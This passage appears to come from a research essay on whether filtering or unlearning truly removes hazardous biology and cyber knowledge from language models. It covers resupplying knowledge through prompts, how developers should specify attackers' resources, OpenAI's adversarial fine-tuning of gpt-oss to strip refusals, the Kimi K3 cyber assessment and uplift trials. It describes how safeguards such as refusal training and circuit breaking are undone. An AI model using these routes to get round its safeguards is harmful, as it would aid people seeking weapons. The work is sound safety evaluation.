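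| Model that never saw the material | 12% | 24% (1 bit gained) | 96% (3 bits gained) |

The two models look identical both with the question alone and with the abstract. The model that had never seen the material gained 1 bit from the hint, so the hint itself seems to have revealed part of the answer. The unlearned model gained 2 bits from the same hint, and the extra bit presumably came from knowledge left in its weights.

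A model that is confidently wrong can gain more than 2 bits from context on a four-option question. If unlearning has lowered the probability of the right option to 1%, raising it back to 96% is a gain of about 6.6 bits. A note naming the right option would still need only 2 bits, but the model would have to give the note more weight than what it had learned.

### The shortest prompt that works

Another measure reverses the question and looks for the least text that will make a model produce a given passage. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), by Schwarzschild and colleagues, defines the adversarial compression ratio as

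> ratio = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly.

If a 30-token prompt produces a 300-token abstract, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 10. A prompt that short is unlikely to contain the whole abstract, so most of it must have come from the weights. If the shortest working prompt is about as long as the abstract, the prompt could have supplied all of it.

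A high ratio needs careful interpretation, because predictable text compresses well even with a program that has never seen it. The paper suggests comparing the ratio with that of an ordinary compression program or of a language model that never trained on the text. A filtered model can serve as the second baseline. The paper was written with copyright disputes in mind and doesn't argue for a particular threshold.

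To test a removal claim, a developer could compare the ratio before and after the removal. A large drop would show that the model no longer reproduces the text from a short prompt. But it might still retain the facts, since a model can state that an enzyme needs zinc without being able to recite the abstract containing that fact. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the measured ratio is a lower limit.

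### How much training has to supply

Fine-tuning can also either remind a model of something or teach it. Donoway and colleagues measure the difference with excess description length (EDL). Before the model learns from each training example, they record its loss on that example, here measured in bits. After training, they measure the average loss on new examples. Then

> EDL = the sum, over all training examples, of (loss before learning from the example − final average loss).

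Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits, and both end at 0.3 bits. The first already had the knowledge and reaches 0.3 bits after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 1.7, or about 5 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.85 bits above the final level, so its EDL is about 850 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb about 170 times as much information.

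*Bits That Count* applied the measure to real language models and found a gap of this kind. Bringing out an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes a single training example was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted how many weights had to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 weights can store at most 1,600 bits, about as much as the abstract.

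Even when EDL is low, the model may have been missing knowledge that matters for safety, because EDL is an average. Donoway and colleagues note that learning something about rare inputs adds little to a model's average performance. If one question in 1,000 depends on a dangerous fact, learning that fact barely changes the EDL, however much it matters to an attacker.

The measure is also designed for training, whereas resupplying knowledge through context doesn't change the weights. A tester could adapt it by adding each solved example to the prompt, instead of training on it, and recording the loss on the next one. If the loss fell sharply after two or three examples, that would suggest the model still had the knowledge and needed little help to use it, provided that a model without the knowledge didn't improve as fast.

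### Supplying a skill

Some tasks need a skill as well as facts, and it is less clear how well a prompt can supply a skill. Translation is a useful test because a language has both vocabulary and rules. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The models could translate somewhat, but not as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues later tested the parts of the book separately and found that almost all of the benefit to translation came from its translated example sentences, and very little from the grammatical explanations that make up much of the book.

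If this holds in other fields, a textbook's worked examples may matter more than its theory, and the length of the context is a poor guide to how much skill it supplies. But translation may be unusual, because a model that already knows many languages can do a lot with a few matched sentences.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from context more broadly. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material or used obscure sources. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks, so the knowledge was almost entirely missing from its weights. The models are therefore a fair stand-in for ones trained on perfectly filtered data.

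With the context, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. This looks very different from the near-complete recovery in O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts, but the tasks were much harder and the marking was strict. An answer had to meet every one of its requirements, of which there were 16.6 on average. If a model met each requirement independently with probability p, solving 23.7% of the tasks would need

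> p = 0.237^(1/16.6) ≈ 0.92.

A model could therefore meet about 90% of the requirements and still fail three-quarters of the tasks. The share it actually meets is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in the same answers. Between a third and nearly half of each model's failed answers also contained formatting errors, which an attacker might not care about.

Performance varied widely by type of task. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations. The models found it harder to give legal advice, which requires judgement about a messy situation. They averaged 11.8% on tasks that required inferring a law from data or working within a simulated environment. It seems easier to supply a rule in context than to supply the ability to discover one, which matters when a removal claim covers experimental work.

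Missing information explains few of these failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items in the detailed specifications for CL-bench tasks to the task or its context. Twelve methods for helping models learn from the context gave only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt.

The CL-bench scores date from February 2026, and several of the models have much stronger successors. Another test suggests how quickly such scores can go out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game that takes people dozens of games to master. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that leading models showed no improvement over 30 games. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude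 Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially, and that they did so over only 10 games. A developer who says that a skill can't be picked up from context should therefore name the model and the test date, and repeat the test for each new model.

### How much fits in the context

The length of the context limits how much anyone can supply at once. Judging by the fine-tuning runs of O'Brien and colleagues, the 24,453 papers in the biology forget set contain about 150 million tokens, or roughly 6,100 each. Willison (2026) reported in August that Hy4 Preview, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent, can read a million tokens at a time. That is enough for

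> 1,000,000 / 6,100 ≈ 164 papers,

or about 0.7% of the forget set. Reading all of it would take about 150 full contexts. Tencent's previous model, released only a month earlier, could read 256,000 tokens, or about 42 papers.

These figures probably understate how well pasting papers into a prompt can substitute for training on the whole field, because papers repeat one another and nobody needs all of them for one task. At 300 tokens each, more than 3,300 abstracts would fit in a million tokens, or about 14% of the set. The same space could instead hold about three 500-page textbooks, which condense a field much more than research papers do.

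A model may not be able to use all the text that fits in its context. The inputs in CL-bench averaged only 10,400 tokens, about 1% of a million-token context, and models still failed most of the tasks. They also did worse as the inputs got longer, so a user who fills the context with 164 papers may get less out of the model than one who picks the right three.

With a search tool, the model no longer has to fit the field's papers in its context all at once. It can look up three papers for one step of a task, using about 18,000 tokens, then write down what it learned and clear the rest before the next step. Over 100 steps it could read 300 papers, almost twice what fits in the context at once, and it could keep going. Time, money and its skill at searching then limit how much it can read.

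Searching well may take knowledge. Picking one paper out of 24,453 takes up to log₂ 24,453, or about 14.6 bits, far more than the 2 bits needed to answer a four-option question about it. In the open-book test, the researchers picked the paper for the model. With a search tool, the model has to find it by writing a query. This is often easy because the model can copy specialist terms from the question, but a vague request may leave a filtered model without the right words to search for. Testers should therefore save the model's queries as well as the pages it reads. If the model searches for an obscure technique by name before any page has mentioned it, some of the knowledge was still in its weights.

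## Specifying the attacker's resources

Whether a filtered model "cannot" do a task depends partly on its user's resources. A model that can search the web for a hundred steps gathers far more of the missing knowledge than one that reads a single pasted abstract. A biology student with a free account and one afternoon may get nowhere with a filtered model that a funded laboratory could put to use within weeks. A developer who claims that the model gives attackers no meaningful help has to say which attackers the claim covers. A developer who claims that the model fails at a task has to say the same, because the attacker's resources determine which contexts the model will receive.

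### What to state

| Resource | What the developer should state | What readers can't tell if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Training in the subject and, separately, experience with machine learning | Whether the claim covers specialists or only beginners |
| Time | Hours, weeks or months of work | Whether a failure after one afternoon says anything about a longer effort |
| Money | A budget, including what the attacker can spend on running the model | Whether the attacker could simply have paid for more |
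| Documents held | Which texts the attacker can paste in | Whether the removed knowledge is missing in practice |
| Search and tools | Browser, databases, programming tools and any blocked sites | Whether the model could have fetched the knowledge itself |
| Attempts | The number of tries, and whether the attacker learns which ones worked | Whether a low success rate amounts to failure |
| Access to weights | None, a fine-tuning service, theft or a free download | Whether refusal training and circuit breaking still protect anything |
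| Fine-tuning data and compute | The amount of text, its source and the length of training | Whether the removal held up or the tester stopped early |

The attacker's documents are the resource that matters most for a removal claim. A closed-book test represents an attacker with no papers and no search tool, and an open-book test represents one who has the paper that states the answer. Many attackers fall in between, with a textbook or a few papers on neighbouring subjects. If the developer says the model "cannot" do something and doesn't mention documents, readers will probably assume the claim covers ordinary use, which includes pasting documents into the prompt.

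Skill needs two entries because someone can know a lot of virology without being able to fine-tune a model, and vice versa. Time and money are partly interchangeable, since an attacker can save time by paying for more computing power or hiring help, but money doesn't shorten the time cells take to grow.

The number of attempts can turn a failure into a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

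> chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. They also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether it worked, while someone growing a culture may wait weeks to find out.

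Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a claim about such a model is incomplete if it ignores fine-tuning. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, fine-tuning was enough to undo circuit breaking.

### What the developers' frameworks specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the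 model for these tests.

This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but was still applying the thresholds in September 2026, when it designated its model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July) describes its attackers in more detail but gives less guidance on how to run the tests. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attacker is a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team with resources such as millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes.

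| Resource | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A novice with "a basic relevant technical background"; an expert at the Critical level | A basic technical background; recent PhDs for novel weapons |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Money | Not stated | Millions of dollars for novel weapons, otherwise not stated |
| Tools | The best available scaffolds | No test settings |
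| Search | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |
| Attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access to weights | Tests should match the access that attackers will have | Covers product users and people who steal the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Required if OpenAI will release the weights | Mentions modified weights, without data or compute |
| Documents given to the model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

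OpenAI and Anthropic define a beginner slightly differently. OpenAI's novice has a *relevant* background, while a physics graduate with no biology seems to meet Anthropic's description. The same model could therefore be below one company's threshold and above the other's, even if both companies ran identical tests.

Neither document's main text mentions papers or notes that the attacker gives the model. OpenAI's aim of approximating what an attacker could extract arguably covers them, since pasting in a paper is among the easiest things an attacker can do. But two testers could both follow the framework and get different results because only one put papers in the prompt. The 2021 baseline describes what the person could use without the model, and it refers to tools, so it is unclear how to treat a paper published in 2024.

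This omission probably did little harm when developers were testing models that had learned the dangerous material in training, because such models may gain only a little from seeing it again in a paper. For a filtered model, the paper can account for nearly all of the difference between failure and success, so a framework written for ordinary models omits the case where a removal claim is weakest.

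Anthropic could specify the attacker's resources in its risk reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report has to set out the relevant threat models (the specific ways a model might cause harm), the evidence about the model's capabilities, and the safeguards. The policy doesn't list which of the attacker's resources a threat model has to include, but it allows Anthropic to include them.

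Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies capability levels at which models may pose severe risks. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments. That standard identifies who might steal the weights. The person who later uses them may have quite different skills, so a removal claim would need to describe that person separately.

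Regulation draws partly on the same company documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under California's law on frontier AI and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. It includes a risk analysis stage and placeholders for a developer to complete, where a list of the attacker's resources would fit easily.

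Vague conditions are less of a problem when a developer claims that a model *can* do something. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". OpenAI can support this claim with a single combination of tools and access with which Astra succeeds. A developer who claims that a model cannot do something has to state which combinations the claim covers.

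### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI specified most of the attacker's resources on the list when it prepared to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a capable attacker could still do with the model.

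Their attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist training data, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing power, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The two-sentence description covers skill, money, access to weights and fine-tuning. It doesn't give a time limit, and the budget could be anywhere from $1 million to almost $10 million.

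The researchers first removed refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities with some adjustment to the training settings. The researchers then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. The training material included expert datasets and the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, so WMDP was no longer a fair test of the result. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

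The researchers tested the result on four sets of questions of their own and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. One of their own sets used 52 procedures that PhD biologists had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For another set, the researchers blocked some websites so that a browsing model couldn't look up the answers.

| Comparison model | How the adversarially trained gpt-oss did in biology |
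|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, in a version that doesn't refuse | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on SecureBio's tests |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Slightly better at finding errors in procedures; 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests, where both could browse |
| Kimi K2 | About equal on practical knowledge that is seldom written down |
| All three open-weight models tested, including Qwen 3 Thinking | About equal on long written answers; clearly better on the unpublished procedures |

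gpt-oss still did worse than the human experts at finding errors in procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

The conclusion depends largely on the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. gpt-oss equalled o3 on the SecureBio tests, which leaves a fairly thin margin, and OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The comparison with the open-weight models errs in the other direction, because Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss adversarial training but used the other models as released. Similar training might have closed or reversed some of the gaps.

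Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending the refusals and adding the browser. A closed-book test of the same model would therefore have left out the browser, one of the two main sources of the attacker's advantage.

The browser hardly helped in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. They blocked sites that contained solutions and any page that included the hidden text. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. On professional-level challenges, its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, every model tested scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

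The model wrongly estimated how long commands would take, abandoned promising approaches too early, and made mistakes with its tools. Missing facts about security had little to do with these failures, so more documents would probably not have prevented them, though better scaffolds or a stronger model might have.

The researchers also estimated what more attempts would achieve, using a version of the earlier formula that allows for repeated mistakes:

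> chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is smaller, each further attempt adds less. With p at 10% and α at 0.5, ten attempts give a 28% chance of success instead of 65%. They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public program code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before then.

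### What the gpt-oss study found about filtering

OpenAI roughly halved the material it took from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. To see whether this made a difference, the researchers compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such reduction and scored about the same on general tests. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two did about equally well.

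This is weak evidence against filtering. Halving the biology material is much milder than removing it, since a fact that appeared 40 times in the training data would still appear about 20 times. The two models presumably also differed in other ways that affect their knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues' comparison of otherwise identical models is a much better test.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since o4-mini had seen more of it and was no better. That seems reasonable for the biology text that OpenAI cut by half. The argument doesn't apply to the hazardous documents that a separate filter removed, and the researchers acknowledge that putting those back might make the model more capable. The study's simulated worst-case attacker has an enormous computing budget but never retrains the model on those documents.

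### The assessment of Kimi K3

Government institutes faced different constraints when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly published a preliminary assessment of its cyberattack abilities on July 23, 2026. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and planned to release the weights by July 27.

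The main test was ExploitBench, in which a model is given a known flaw in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. It has 41 tasks, and models get credit for each stage they reach. The final stage, arbitrary code execution, lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

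The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. If the tasks are typical of similar ones, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

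The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure the most the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. This is a sensible way to compare capability, but it doesn't show how much help an ordinary attacker could get from each model. The public versions of the US models have their safeguards on, so an attacker without a jailbreak might well get more help from Kimi K3 despite its lower score.

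The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the assessment. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability is based on ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models use more tasks from more areas, so they give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. They don't describe any fine-tuning, which anyone could try once the weights were public. UK AISI planned to test the model again after the release, on the same basis as other open-weight models.

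A capability removal claim has to include the number of attempts, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. In the network attack, Kimi K3 got about halfway on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, however, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

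Both tests also gave the model something to start from. ExploitBench supplied the flaw, and the network simulation began with the attacker already inside. The simulated network had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty. These conditions make a low score more informative than it would be if the model had to find the flaw itself, but they make a high score less informative, because a real attacker might never find the flaw or get into the network. The limit of 100 million tokens was generous, enough to read about 16,000 papers as long as those in the WMDP biology forget set if the model did nothing else.

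The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned largely from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks. A US official has accused Moonshot of training on such outputs. If this is right, Kimi K3's weakness comes from something like accidental data filtering, and an attacker might repair part of it by supplying the missing material. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation, because a model could also do badly on the hardest attacks if it is generally weaker at long technical tasks. In that case, extra documents would help much less.

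The comparison was soon out of date. OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the flaws used in the benchmark were already public, OpenAI worried that the model had seen material about them in training. It therefore built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and also found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said the results came from a version with special access for security work, not the default product.

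### Whether the list is too long

A reasonable objection is that nobody will write or read claims with so many conditions. Eight resources with three levels each describe 3^8 = 6,561 possible attackers, and testing even a hundred of them would be impractical. A long specification may also look more precise than it is, since nobody knows how many attackers have exactly $50,000 and a degree in microbiology. A developer could also choose an attacker who lacks the one resource that would make the model dangerous.

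Security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades by giving each standard kind of attacker a short name. For example, cryptographers call an encryption scheme secure against a chosen-plaintext attack if an attacker with limited computing power, who can have any messages encrypted, still can't learn anything useful about other people's messages. The name is useful because cryptographers agree on its definition. AI developers don't yet have such agreement, since the two companies define a beginner differently, but a few standard attackers would be enough to start with.

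One test can also cover many attackers. An attacker can always leave some resources unused, so a developer making a failure claim can concentrate on the strongest attacker the claim covers. The test still has to use those resources well. In the gpt-oss study, the cybersecurity model had a browser but rarely used it, so its failures don't show what an attacker who searched well would achieve.

Testing only the strongest attacker can't support the claim that a model gives no meaningful help, because it could miss the people who benefit most. A specialist who already has all the papers may gain nothing from a model that would greatly help a beginner. The developer therefore needs to test at least one less skilled attacker too. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model, have to choose their participants with this in mind.

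Publishing the specification carries some risk, because attackers can learn from it what to try. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by describing their training only in general terms and keeping the modified models private. A developer reveals very little by stating the attacker's skill, budget, tools and number of attempts, or by saying that the prompt contained published papers. The papers' titles reveal more, but the developer can leave them out of the public version and show them to an outside reviewer.

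## Measuring what the model adds for someone who already has the text

If a filtered model answers the enzyme question only after the user pastes in the abstract, the user could have read the answer there, and it is hard to see what the model added. This is the strongest reason for not counting resupply against a removal claim. O'Brien and colleagues gave it in a footnote to their open-book test, where they wrote that language models "are likely to offer limited uplift" when an attacker has a search tool, because the attacker could use the tool without the model.

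Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the argument more generally in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, where they define the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the risk it adds beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. An open-weight model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so does the internet, so researchers who don't agree on a baseline can draw opposite conclusions from the same output. In their view, a full analysis covers the threat, the existing risk and defences, evidence of the added risk, how easily society could defend against it, and the assumptions made. They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete.

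The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a model's added risk as minimal if it only repeats information that is already cheap and accessible elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations still don't measure models against such baselines. It also warns that a comparison made at release isn't enough, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards, and recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

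The marginal-risk argument can support the claim that a model gives an attacker no meaningful help, but not the claim that the model fails even when the paper is in its prompt.

### Why O'Brien changed his mind

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien wrote that the footnote had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. At that time, models offered no obvious advantage to an attacker who already had a search tool or the relevant documents. A year later, AI agents were running his experiments around the clock, and they helped him enormously even though he already knew how to program.

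The footnote compares two ways of getting information, and a chatbot that summarises a paper may well add little to it. But an agent can also write a program, run it, notice that it failed and try again, which someone who has read the manual would still have to do themselves.

O'Brien's experience is one person's impression, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Agents have improved a lot since then. Programming also suits agents unusually well because they can do the whole job on a computer.

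*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides evidence from a harmless task about people who already have the text. Five researchers tried to reproduce the computations in 20 published papers, with and without agents. With agents, they finished faster and recovered better when they got stuck. This supports O'Brien's point, but the study was tiny, the participants were also its authors, and they had no reference results to check their reproductions against.

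### Finding, understanding and doing the work

Much of the disagreement is about what holds an attacker back.

| Main obstacle | What having the text achieves | What a model could still add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the information | Removes the obstacle | Very little |
| Understanding it | Helps only if the attacker can follow it | Explanations, answers to questions and corrections |
| Doing the work | Tells the attacker what to do | Work on a computer, and advice when a physical step goes wrong |

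The footnote assumes that finding information is the main obstacle, but Kapoor and colleagues suggest in their own footnote that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack. If they are right, keeping facts out of a model may not achieve much, and the model could still help with whatever the real barrier is.

Anthropic points out that a website can't help in real time when someone gets stuck in a complex, unfamiliar process. It expects sufficiently advanced models to provide some of the tacit knowledge involved, meaning practical know-how that is hard to find in writing.

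Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that beginners' lack of tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to making a biological weapon than people often suggest, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that a model adds much, because the easier the practical work is, the more an attacker could do with the text alone.

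### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial measures the model's contribution directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same tasks and internet access, but only one group also gets a model. Random assignment should make the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design, the exact quantity measured or the direction of the effect. For a removal claim, the most important missing detail is what the comparison group had access to. People with internet access may or may not find the right paper, so the result of an ordinary trial combines the model's help with finding the text and its help with using it.

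The early trials tested planning on paper. In 2024, Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI found that access to a model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone. OpenAI's trial had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Model access raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, described earlier, had groups of only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

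Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, worked either only with models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

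The paper describes the beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The beginners with models also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On many of the sets, however, the models alone did better than beginners using them.

Participants most often named explanations and finding information as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. But when another model analysed their written answers, it found that access to models had increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, with a very wide uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points. It found no significant change in independent research. If the finding about errors is right, a model could still help someone who has the correct paper but misapplies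 it.

A laboratory trial gave different results, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, which ran the trial in 2025, describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks modelled on the steps of producing a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the procedures. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models with their safety classifiers switched off.

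| Trial and measure | Without models | With models | Effect of models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all computer-based tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Success 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues, estimate for a typical laboratory task | Not applicable | Not applicable | Success 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |

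Only nine people completed the three core tasks, five without models and four with them. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate. The result therefore rules out a very large effect but not a substantial one. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

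The result surprised many specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes in an article for METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

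One explanation was that written advice can't replace hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. One task required participants to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded:

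> 12 / 56 ≈ 21%, but 12 / 29 ≈ 41%.

The practical step was therefore probably less of an obstacle than it first seemed, although the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift.

Trials with experts are closer to the case of someone who already has the text. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote virology protocols. Those with a model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the card, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.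 The results support O'Brien's view that knowing a subject doesn't make a model's help redundant, at least for work on a computer.

Expert trials are also becoming more relevant to release decisions. MCNAIR notes in a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic training. Anthropic's assessment now focuses on whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

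### The comparison that would isolate resupply

To measure what a model adds for someone who already has the text, a trial needs three groups that all receive the same text. The first group has only the text, the second also has a filtered model, and the third has an otherwise identical unfiltered model instead. The difference in results between the first two groups shows how much the filtered model helps, and the difference between the last two shows how much of the unfiltered model's help the filter prevents.

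The following completion rates are invented. They show three results that would lead to different conclusions.

| Invented result | Text alone | Text and filtered model | Text and unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is enough | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| The filtered model helps almost as much | 20% | 50% | 54% |
| The filter prevents most of the help | 20% | 24% | 54% |

In the first row, the marginal-risk argument is right, and neither model matters much to someone with the text. In the second, the filtered model adds 30 points, so a claim that it gives no meaningful help would be false. The filter prevents only

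> (54 − 50) / (54 − 20) = 4 / 34 ≈ 12%

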